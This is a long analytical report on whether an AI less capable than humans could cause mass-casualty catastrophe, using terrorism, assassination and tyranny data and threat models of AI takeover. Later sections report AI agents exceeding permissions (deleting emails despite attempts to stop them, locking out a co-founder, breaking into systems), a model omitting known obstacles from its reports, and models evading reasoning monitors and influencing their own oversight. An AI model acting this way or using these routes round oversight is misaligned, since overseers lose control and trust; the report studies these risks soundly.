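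Terrorism researchers long repeated the claim that 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year. In *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, Phillips (2017) compared this claim with eight large data sets and found that, on average, 52 percent of groups did not outlast their first year, with a range of 25 to 74 percent across the data sets. In three of the four data sets Phillips checked for longer-term survival, more than half of the groups that got through their first year were gone before their tenth.

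The selection effect is visible even here. Three of the smaller data sets show groups living longest, probably because their compilers overlooked small groups that vanished quickly. Without those three, the average first-year failure rate rises to 68 percent. (The larger data sets may have the opposite fault, since some of their short-lived "groups" could be aliases of other groups.)

Individual plots also often fail. Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson (2017), in *Jihadist Plots in the United States*, identified 109 plots against the American homeland between January 1993 and February 2016. Only 13 were completed and successful, and only the attacks of 2001 killed thousands. The authorities or others completely foiled 72 percent of the plots and partially foiled another 9 percent. These were interim figures from a project that later grew to 121 American plots and 314 in allied countries. The project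 included failures because, according to START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), what terrorists planned to do is also evidence of their intentions and capabilities.

Failed sects and political parties are harder to count, because a preacher with few followers rarely breaks a law or appears in a newspaper. The party Hitler joined in 1919 was one of dozens of small nationalist groups in Germany after the First World War, and hardly anyone now remembers who led the others.

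In these counts, most people who tried something violent and ambitious failed. Those who succeeded may have been more able than those who failed, not merely luckier. To isolate luck, we need cases in which chance alone separated success from failure.

### Bullets that missed

Assassination attempts are close to a natural experiment. A gunman who fires at a president may hit or miss by a few centimetres, and the state of the country has little effect on which happens. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, used this to compare countries whose leaders died with countries whose leaders narrowly survived. They found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of these the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. John F. Kennedy was shot dead in a moving car 265 feet from the gunman. Idi Amin survived an attempt in 1976 when a grenade thrown at him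 bounced off his chest and killed several bystanders.

The comparison works only if success was a matter of chance. Jones and Olken checked whether countries where the leader died had differed beforehand from countries where the leader survived. They compared eight characteristics, including democracy, war and the leader's age, and found a statistically significant difference only in population. With eight comparisons, one such difference is not surprising.

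When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year than when the attempt failed. Ten years later the gap was 19 points, though it had mostly faded after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. (These figures come from a 2007 draft. The version Jones and Olken published in 2009 reaches the same general conclusions.)

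So a small accident can redirect a country for a decade, but only because a particular autocrat mattered so much to how it was run. This fits the evidence that holding office multiplies the effect of one person's actions. It is weaker evidence about how people gain power, because everyone in the study already led a country. An assassin also could not count on getting the intended result, because about three-quarters of attempts failed and failures had modest effects in the opposite direction. An attempt therefore made a country's future less predictable without shifting it much on average.

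Georg Elser, a German carpenter, came very close to killing Hitler. He spent about a year planning the attack and more than 30 nights secretly hollowing out a pillar in the Munich beer hall where Hitler spoke every November. His bomb went off on time on 8 November 1939 and killed eight people, but Hitler had left 13 minutes earlier. Jones and Olken recount that he left early to catch a train because bad weather had prevented him from flying back to Berlin.

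Elser had no accomplices and little education beyond his trade, and he made no important technical mistake. His case shows that patience and manual skill can achieve a lot without any organization, but may not be enough. Most of the killing for which Hitler is remembered came after that evening, though we can't know what another Nazi leader would have done in his place. Hitler's escape was also less unlikely than the 13 minutes make it seem, because bombs that went off killed the leader in only 7 percent of the attempts Jones and Olken studied, compared with about 30 percent for guns.

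Luck helped the attackers who killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Six armed conspirators, most of them teenagers, waited along his route. One threw a bomb that bounced off the archduke's car and wounded people behind it. Franz Ferdinand later set out to visit the wounded in hospital, but nobody had told his driver about the new route. The driver took a wrong turn and stopped close to Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were fighting a war that would kill at least 15 million people.

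Princip may have set off more harm than anyone else with so little ability. But he shot Franz Ferdinand to help free the South Slavs from Austrian rule. He didn't plan a world war, and governments with large armies and rigid alliances did nearly all the rest. Some historians think those governments would have found another reason to fight. Jones and Olken find no measurable difference between successful and failed assassination attempts in how often a new war began, and suggest that the First World War might have started even if Princip had missed. Their data don't include this case, because Franz Ferdinand was the heir and not yet the ruler. An average over a few hundred attempts could also easily miss an effect that happens once a century.

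### Why one attack can outweigh thousands

Chance seems to have an especially large effect on how many people a terrorist attack kills. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968, which killed an average of 4.35 people each. The worst, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749, more than 600 times the average.

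Human height varies far less than the severity of attacks. The tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, was about one and a half times as tall as an average man. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if heights followed the same kind of distribution as attacks, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as that man, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if values far above the average are much more common than a bell curve would predict. For attacks that kill at least about ten people, the chance of exactly *x* deaths is roughly proportional to *x*^−2.4, so the chance of *x* or more deaths is roughly proportional to *x*^−1.4. Since 10^1.4 is about 25, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 25 times as rare. Out of 625 attacks that kill at least 10 people, we should expect about 25 to kill at least 100 and about one to kill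 at least 1,000.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attack on New York was a fluke. They removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, which left a largest attack of about 500 deaths, and fitted several heavy-tailed curves to the rest. Depending on the curve, the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one they had removed was between 11 and 35 percent. In one version, the chance for any single attack was 0.000027, or about one in 37,000. Over all the attacks this gives

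1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 0.30.

It was fairly likely that one of the attacks would be enormous, though nobody could have said in advance which one. The likelihood depends heavily on the number of attacks. For the decade from 2012, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4 to 12 percent chance of another attack that large if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and a 19 to 46 percent chance if there were 2,000.

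The calculation treats attacks as independent draws from one worldwide process. Statisticians who discussed the work questioned this assumption (Paddock 2013, *Editorial*). Clauset and Woodard themselves think the process is unlikely to stay the same for long, because technology and politics change.

A heavy tail also doesn't show that luck made the largest attacks large. The same curve could arise if a few groups were much more capable than the rest, and the 2001 attacks did take unusual preparation. But luck also played a part in them. In a videotape from late 2001, Osama bin Laden said he had expected only the floors above the impact to collapse.

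### What repeated attempts add

The formula in the last calculation also describes persistence. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.0005, or one in 2,000 (an invented number). A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 independent attempts have about a 39 percent chance of at least one success. If all 1,000 succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 0.05 percent, because the other 999 attempts only repeat the result of the first.

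One person can rarely make so many attempts. Someone who tried once a year for 40 years would have about a 2 percent chance of succeeding, assuming nobody arrested or killed him first. Persistence helps more if his chances improve between attempts. He may learn from his failures, or wait, as Lenin did, for a war to weaken the government. Aum Shinrikyo failed repeatedly with biological weapons for much the same reasons, so ten more attempts with the same people and methods might have added very little to its chance of success.

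Independence is a better assumption for separate groups of human plotters. A cell in Jakarta and a cell in Madrid have different members and plans and face different police forces, so one can succeed where the other fails. They aren't completely independent, because plotters copy each other and governments tighten security after an attack.

Attempts by copies of one AI are more likely to succeed or fail together, because the copies share their training and so their blind spots. Their circumstances can still differ, since one copy may deal with a careless administrator and another with a careful one. This argument is based on how such systems work, and testing would be needed to show how strongly the outcomes are linked.

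Suppose, as a mixed case, that there is a 5 percent chance that the plan is within the model's ability. If it is, each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, depending on circumstances; otherwise, every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 chance of success, as before.

| Attempts | Independent | Mixed | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
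| 100 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 5.0% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 5.0% | 0.05% |

In the mixed case, adding more copies of the AI soon stops helping. Extra copies make up for bad luck but not for missing abilities, and a subhuman AI by definition lacks some abilities.

All three columns assume that a failure has no effect on later attempts, which favors the attacker. If every failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, even an unlimited number of attempts would have a combined chance of only about 0.1 percent. People who caught one copy of an AI misbehaving could shut down or restrict all the others, which is harder to do to every terrorist cell. An AI that made all its attempts at once would avoid this problem.

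Correlation between attempts also makes the rare success much worse. A thousand attempts at *p* = 0.0005 produce half a success on average in every column. But if all the attempts succeed or fail together, that average comes from a one in 2,000 chance of a thousand successes at once. If each success killed thousands of people, together they would kill millions.

### Why almost nobody causes a catastrophe

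The most natural objection to the argument from dangerous humans is probably that billions of people have ordinary intelligence and almost none of them cause catastrophes. Suppose ten billion people have been adults at some time in the past century, and 10,000 of them, or one in a million, were each mainly responsible for thousands of deaths. If such people are so rare, the things they had besides intelligence must be extremely scarce, and we shouldn't expect an AI weaker than an ordinary person to have them.

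The objection is even stronger for people who clearly wanted to kill. Anders Breivik prepared for a long time, attacked unarmed teenagers on an island, and murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. Of the 13,274 deadly attacks that Clauset and Woodard studied, only one killed more than about 500 people. These attackers had normal human abilities and freedom of movement, and an AI below human level might share only their willingness to murder.

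The main reply is that few people try to kill thousands. Most of the attackers in such a database wanted to frighten a government or kill particular enemies, and many would have seen thousands of deaths as bad for their cause. Ordinary people have even less reason to try, since they have families and jobs, and nearly all of them would be horrified by the idea.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, that the ability and the motive to do great harm "may even be negatively correlated". His example is someone able to release a plague. Such a person probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. There are exceptions, but they are rare enough to become famous. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, killed people with mail bombs and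 evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that terrorists are often better educated than their neighbours. Amodei answers that if an attack demands high ability, everyone who succeeds at it must have high ability, however ability and motive are related in the population. For example, in an invented population of a billion, one million people are able to carry out a certain attack. One in 10,000 of them wants to, compared with one in 1,000 of everyone else.

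| | Able | Not able |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 million | 999 million |
| Who want to attack | 100 | 999,000 |
| Who could succeed | 100 | 0 |

Highly able people here are a tenth as likely as others to want the attack, but anyone who studied only the successful attackers would find that all of them were highly able and might conclude that ability leads to violence. If a new technology let everyone carry out the attack, the number of potential attackers would rise from 100 to almost a million. Amodei worries that AI will give this ability to people who want to kill. He concedes that a process lasting months may demand more patience than most disturbed people have, but he thinks this is flimsy protection.

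The argument is about people who misuse AI, but it is also relevant to misaligned AI. The long career that gives a virologist her skill also gives her a salary, colleagues and a reputation to protect. Training can make an AI more capable without giving it anything comparable to lose. So if people rarely cause catastrophes mostly because those who could don't want to, that is little reassurance about an AI that does want something catastrophic.

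Another explanation is that the means don't exist. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap procedure by which a few people with typical education and resources could do catastrophic damage to humanity. He writes that we know of no such recipe today, though he expects people to discover some eventually. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill nearly everyone and could not find a way, which supports the view that such groups lack the ability and means, at least for harm to humanity as a whole. The evidence is weaker for attacks that kill thousands, since the 2001 hijackers found a way.

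The rarity of catastrophes can't tell us which explanation is right. The expected number of catastrophes is

*N* × *m* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of people, *m* is the share of them who try and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Say there are six billion adults and one catastrophe per decade. Perhaps one adult in a million tried, so that 6,000 people made an attempt and each had a one in 6,000 chance. Or perhaps only ten people tried, and each had a one in ten chance. The history books would look the same. But a misaligned AI that is already trying, with abilities and means like theirs, would be 600 times as likely to succeed in the second world as in the first.

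Counting attempts should help separate persistence from luck, and the many foiled plots are some evidence that attackers' chances are low. But people who expect to fail usually don't start, so a lack of ability shows up in the data as a lack of attempts. Officers wait until a coup looks promising, and someone who hates the world but has no idea how to kill thousands may never form a plan that anyone could discover.

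The base rate also depends heavily on whom we count. Jones and Olken took their leaders from a list of 2,440 people who led countries between 1875 and 2004. If only 100 of them were each mainly responsible for thousands of deaths, the rate is 4 percent, about 40,000 times the one in a million for people in general. The true number is surely higher than 100, since the period includes two world wars. The kind of person who seeks power must explain some of the difference, and leaders are probably somewhat more intelligent than average, but neither comes close to explaining a factor of 40,000. An AI with only an email account is more like a member of the public, while an AI whose instructions an army or a ministry carries out is more like the leaders on that list.

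## Would a subhuman AI have comparable position and persistence?

An AI system can already have something like an official position, because companies give it access to their code, accounts and computers. Persistence is more doubtful. In late 2026 the best systems can finish programming tasks that take a person about a week, but Stalin's rise and al-Qaeda's preparations took years, and both met opposition. How much an AI could do with either advantage depends on which abilities it lacks.

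### Why "subhuman" is not one level

Scott Alexander's scale from chimpanzees to Einstein gives each mind a single number. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no good scale of this kind exists for AI. Unlike a degree on a thermometer, a point on an AI test doesn't represent a fixed amount, because the test measures something related to ability but not identical to it. If Lewis is right, it makes little sense to call a system 90 percent as able as a person, and it is more useful to ask what the system is worse at.

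In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge produced a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports this in *AI #196* and, in the same issue, calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

Training explains part of this unevenness. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answer. It is much harder when success is slow to confirm or hard to define, as in choosing a research direction. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, included some such tasks in its November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models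 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Success rates also vary a lot within one company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 79% of training-run checks and 46% of short research tasks without human help. These figures come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

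| Kind of work | Done without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing software that runs models for users | 25% |

The dangerous people in this report drew on at least five abilities: technical skill, judgement about plans, an understanding of other people, concealment and physical action. Current systems are strongest in technical skill. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In these fields the model may well be more useful than some of Aum Shinrikyo's scientists were.

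AI agents are clearly weak at judging plans. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing promising ideand judging the quality of work. The agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Asahara's followers similarly avoided telling him that a weapons project was failing, which set the sect back by years.

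The evidence on how well AI models understand people is mixed. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants. This is one blogger's reading of users' reactions. Also, a model that misreads vague instructions might still be persuasive in conversation.

AI models seem to be getting better at concealment. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. The September 11 hijackers needed a different skill, because they had to live unnoticed among strangers for months. An AI inside a company would mainly have to evade monitors like the ones in OpenAI's tests.

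An AI can act physically only through machines that people connect to it or people who act for it. Without them, it could not have hollowed out a pillar in a beer hall, as Georg Elser did.

A system with this profile is subhuman in the sense used here, even if it can prove theorems that no mathematician could. It is unlike any of the human perpetrators, most of whom had ordinary judgement and little technical skill.

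### Permissions as position

An AI agent's position consists of its permissions, such as a password, a budget or the right to change a program. People grant these because an agent without them can do little more than give advice.

At OpenAI the permissions are already extensive. According to iXBT, agents there did 5.7 working days of work per researcher each day in October 2026, up from 0.5 earlier, with a working day defined as eight hours of continuous operation. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day. Agents are also beginning to spend people's money. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that purchases through AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, though from such a small base that they hardly affect the economy.

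Withdrawing the permissions would mean losing a lot of useful work. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's people or 30 percent of its computing power. Stated preferences are rough evidence, and AI researchers are unusually keen users, but the answers suggest that a manager who wanted to switch the agents off would face strong resistance.

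An AI's software permissions differ from a political office in two ways. Software doesn't check whether an order is legitimate, so an agent with the right password doesn't have to win anyone over, as a coup leader must win over commanders. But the password gives the agent no authority over people who learn what it is doing. Hitler's civil servants knew who he was and kept working for him, whereas an engineer who discovered a misaligned agent could revoke its access within minutes and would have strong reason to.

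Stalin avoided this kind of dismissal because his office let him choose the people who would vote on whether to keep him. An agent that helps build the systems that monitor it, or that train its successor, might gain a similar advantage. OpenAI's agents already do some of this work. The opportunity is still small because they mostly fail at building training and testing environments, and people check the results. It will grow if the agents improve without better checking.

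Agents have also exceeded their permissions. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), an essay on how people might mishandle advanced AI (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), describes two cases at Meta. In one, a director of alignment, whose job was to keep AI under control, connected an agent to her email. It began deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand. In the other, an internal agent posted a wrong answer without approval. An employee followed it, and for a time staff could see sensitive data they weren't authorized to access.

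OpenAI has reported a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July 2026, as dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform*. During a security evaluation, agents gained access that nobody had granted them. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an account of a GPT-6.2 Astra agent that took over a company's group of agents, froze the lead agent and locked a co-founder out of his main interface. A content filter had already stopped the lead agent, so the takeover may have begun as an attempt to restart the work.

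These incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes exceed their authority and that people don't always notice in time. They are much weaker evidence of danger on the scale of thousands of deaths. Nobody died, people soon regained control in the Meta cases, and the agents may not have had any aim beyond the task at hand. But the case of the wrong answer shows that an agent can cause a security failure without any skill. An employee trusted the answer and had the permissions the agent lacked.

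### Can an AI keep to a plan for years?

Elser worked on his bomb for about a year. The September 11 attacks took about two and a half years from approval, and Stalin needed more than seven to get from General Secretary to undisputed ruler. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the closest measure of persistence for AI, the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In early 2025 METR observed that agents struggled more with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" than with any single step (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR 2025). One would expect that weakness to matter most in a long campaign.

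It has shrunk quickly. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about two hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

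Two and a half years is about 130 working weeks. Getting from one week to 130 takes log₂(130) ≈ 7 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take about 25 months. If the trend continued, an AI could succeed half the time at projects as long as al-Qaeda's by the end of 2028.

The starting point is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changed, but that individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, an error of that size would move the date by only about four months.

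A bigger problem is that the horizon is a poor measure of how an AI would do in a struggle for power. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low standard. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 percent but only about four hours at 80 percent. METR's original tasks were also unlike a struggle for power. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer scores the tasks automatically, no other agents take part, and few tasks punish a mistake. Stalin's rivals were trying to defeat him, and a single mistake could have ended his career.

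Agents' time horizons are far shorter in real work than on tests. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. One reason for the gap is that METR measures a task's length by how long it takes generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that the real-world horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the test results would predict, so the 25 months above is probably too short for any project that resembles real work.

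Mistakes matter less if the agent can try again. Suppose a plan has 130 stages of a week each. Every attempt at a stage succeeds with probability *s*, and a failed attempt exposes the plan and ends it with probability *q*. Otherwise the agent repeats the stage. The chance of getting through one stage before exposure is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*),

and the chance of completing the plan is that number to the power of 130.

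| Success per attempt | Chance that a failure ends the plan | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 27% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.0004% |
| 90% | 1% | 87% |
| 90% | 10% | 24% |

The numbers are invented and the stages wouldn't be independent, but the pattern is still useful. An unreliable agent has a fair chance of succeeding if almost nobody notices its failures, and practically none if one failure in ten exposes it. A more reliable agent can survive much closer attention. So an AI's unreliability matters most where people watch it carefully.

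The calculation also assumes that the agent still has the same aim two years later. A language model does not normally remember earlier sessions, so an agent on a long task relies on its own notes, which can be wrong and which an overseer can read or delete. Timothy McVeigh could remember his plan to bomb a building without notes. *Minimum Viable Exterminator*, an essay on how little an AI would need to kill everyone, predicts that early attempts will fail for reasons as simple as a change of goal or a lack of memory.

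Whether restarting an agent removes its aim depends on where the aim came from. If training produced the aim, every new session starts with it, and the agent might work towards it even without notes. If the aim came from something the agent read during a task, restarting the agent without its notes would probably remove the aim.

Shutdown is a more serious obstacle. When Hitler left prison, he still had his ambitions, his memories and many of his followers. An AI that people have shut down resumes only if someone runs it again, and they may run a different model instead. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after less than three months. A plan that took two and a half years would have to survive several such replacements, and the later models might not share the aim. Lenin could also wait for a war, whereas an agent that runs only while it has a task wouldn't notice an opportunity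 that came between tasks.

An AI also has some advantages. It doesn't get tired, bored or old, and it has no family or career that might give it second thoughts. These advantages would matter most for an agent that people keep running indefinitely, with permanent access and its own store of notes, because it would need no one's help to continue. Companies have commercial reasons to build such agents.

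### Would the first AI able to destroy us be barely able?

A writer in Refine, a programme for new AI alignment researchers, argued that people may be close to the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilization, because greater intelligence wasn't needed and is harder to evolve. By the same reasoning, the first AI able to destroy humanity would be barely able to, and would arrive before anything like a superintelligence. The writer added that the intelligence needed to destroy humanity falls as people hand over control, since an AI that starts with the resources it needs doesn't have to be clever enough to acquire them.

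A commenter replied that an AI less intelligent than himself could not wipe out humanity directly, because he could see no way to do it himself. He thought improving an AI takes about the ability of a good AI researcher, and destroying humanity takes more. An AI approaching the threshold for destroying humanity would therefore improve itself first and be far above that threshold by the time it acted. Developers also increase model size in large steps. Nobody built a model 90 percent as big as GPT-3 before building GPT-3, so the first model above the threshold could be well above it. An AI with a 99 percent chance of success might also wait another week to improve its odds.

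The commenter's comparison with himself is the weakest part of his reply. He has no army, laboratory or ministry, and Kaltenbrunner, with an IQ of 113, could not have organized mass murder as a private citizen either. The commenter's limits in his own position are therefore little evidence of what a mind like his could do with much wider permissions.

His point about self-improvement has become stronger. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). So AI is already speeding up AI research, even though there is no sign that it could destroy humanity. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that systems produced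 by such a feedback loop could easily overpower civilization in a conflict, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the METR researchers' work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

This differs somewhat from what the commenter predicted, because Anthropic's staff use the models mainly as assistants and the company decides what to train. A misaligned AI trying to improve itself in secret would have to do the research alone and find the computing power. In a METR experiment that The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*, six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and others made no real progress. Newer models would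 probably do better, but for now an AI could have dangerous permissions well before it could improve itself without help.

The two sides also disagree less about smaller disasters. The commenter accepted that weak AI might cause failures first, and gave the example of a fault that makes many aircraft dive at once. That could kill thousands of people, which is enough to count as a catastrophe in this report. His argument is about extinction, and it gives little reason to think an AI would need to be highly capable to cause thousands of deaths.

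### How competent are the defenders?

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that most stories of AI takeover assume a fairly competent civilization and so need a brilliant AI to defeat it. It considers what a moderately intelligent AI could do if governments ignored early warnings, companies skipped safety measures to save a little money, and some people openly helped. In one of its examples from OpenAI, a programming error reversed a training signal, and the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

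In the earlier model, careless defenders reduce both *t*, the ability that a given harm requires, and *q*, the chance that a failure ends the plan. There is some historical support for this. Obote left Amin in command of the army long after he had reason to distrust him, and Papen thought that two Nazi ministers in the cabinet were too few to matter.

But an attack can fail even when defenders are careless. The Japanese police mostly left Aum Shinrikyo alone for years, and its biological weapons still failed. The AIs in the essay's main scenario are slightly better than people in the relevant fields, so the essay doesn't argue specifically about subhuman AI. A commenter on the essay objects that human extinction is much less likely without AI self-improvement. He expects disasters large enough to stop AI development by disrupting chip factories or research labs, but small enough to leave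 survivors. Defenders could also learn from a first serious attempt that narrowly failed, and later attempts would then require more ability.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are more optimistic about the defenders. They distinguish capability from power and argue that people can keep power away from a highly capable system. One method is to give a system only the access its task requires, which is called the principle of least privilege. Others are monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it behaves abnormally, and fail-safes that limit the damage when something breaks. They also expect AI to take decades to spread in fields where mistakes are dangerous. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when its capability increases.

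Limiting an AI's power is the most practical answer to the argument from dangerous humans. If Amin's office enabled most of the harm he did, then denying an AI similar power should prevent most of the harm it could do. But by the same reasoning, a weak AI with a lot of power could be more dangerous than a brilliant one with none. This approach also makes safety depend on thousands of separate decisions about access, made by people who gain from granting it. An organization that makes these decisions well can still suffer from another's mistakes. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

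## Did these people depend on allies that an AI would lack?

Companies can limit what a misaligned AI may do by itself, but the dangerous people in this report also did very little by themselves. Local police drew up the lists for Stalin's shooting quotas, and Hong Xiuquan's generals fought his war while he stayed in his palace. The argument from dangerous humans may fail for AI if an AI couldn't get this kind of help.

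Followers obeyed a leader who spoke their language and shared their religion or their enemies. He could reward them with posts or loot, or promise them a place in heaven, and his office or his visions made his orders seem legitimate. A misaligned AI is not human, has no legal property and holds no public office, and most people would probably reject its aims. If an unknown computer program had sent out the order of July 1937, the regional police chiefs would have reported it to Moscow.

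On this view, it hardly matters how little general intelligence Hitler or Amin needed, because each had thousands of willing people to make up for what he lacked. An AI with the same abilities would have no such helpers.

### Why rulers need cooperation

The idea that rulers depend on cooperation is old. Around 1550 the young French lawyer Étienne de La Boétie, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, asked why whole nations put up with a single tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he needs his subjects to spy on and beat one another for him. La Boétie concluded that they could end his rule simply by refusing to serve him, without having to overthrow him.

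La Boétie thought a tyrant's real support was a chain of people who profit from his rule. Five or six accomplices have direct access to the tyrant. Six hundred people profit under them and promote six thousand more, who govern provinces and manage money. Through these people, hundreds of thousands or even millions gain a stake in the tyranny. Guards don't explain a tyrant's safety, since the archers who guarded Roman emperors killed more of them than they saved.

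La Boétie's numbers are rhetorical, but he describes a structure in which a ruler has to win over only a handful of people himself, and they manage the rest. A misaligned AI might therefore need only six well-placed accomplices, which is much easier than persuading a nation. But La Boétie's six served a man who already had a country to plunder, and an AI may have no such reward to offer.

La Boétie's remedy is also harder than he made it sound. The tyrant would fall if everyone stopped serving him, but an official who stops alone may lose his job or his life. Soldiers face the same coordination problem in a coup, and it lets a ruler survive even when most of his subjects hate him.

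Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have more force than their governors, so governments rest on opinion alone. A sultan might drive ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume used "opinion" to mean the beliefs that the government benefits people generally, that the ruler has a right to power, and that people have a right to their property.

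Hume accepted that people also obey out of self-interest, fear and affection, but he thought these motives couldn't create a government. Nobody expects favours from a man without authority, and nobody has much to fear from him, because one man can physically overpower only a few others. Someone must already believe that he is in charge, or believe that others do.

If Hume is right, a misaligned AI could not govern a country through bribes and threats alone. It might still hire a few helpers. Criminals hire strangers who don't consider them legitimate, and those strangers only need to believe they will be paid. Hume's argument is therefore much stronger against an AI that needs a nation's obedience than against one that needs ten accomplices.

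In *On Violence* (1969), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt defined power as people's ability to act together, so it belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. Violence depends on weapons and other tools, and up to a point one person can use it without much support, but even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, who held them down more through solidarity with each other than through superior weapons. Once soldiers stop obeying, a government's weapons are useless to it, and in the Hungarian revolution of 1956 those weapons changed hands within hours.

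Arendt (1969) wrote in *Reflections on Violence*, an earlier version of the book, that single men without supporters never have enough power to use violence. The book says that they can't use it successfully. The change was necessary because a man with one or two helpers can blow up a building, as McVeigh did. Whether he succeeds depends on what he wants. McVeigh killed 168 people but failed to start the uprising against the American government that he had hoped for.

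Arendt also argued that violence can destroy power but never create it. A misaligned AI that had to govern people to achieve its aims would therefore need many more willing supporters than one whose aims led to mass death. She allowed that one development, robot soldiers, could overturn the whole argument, because they might "eliminate the human factor completely" and let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased.

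### What loyalty costs

None of these writers worked out how many supporters a ruler needs or what he must give them. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) outlines a theory that tries to work out both.

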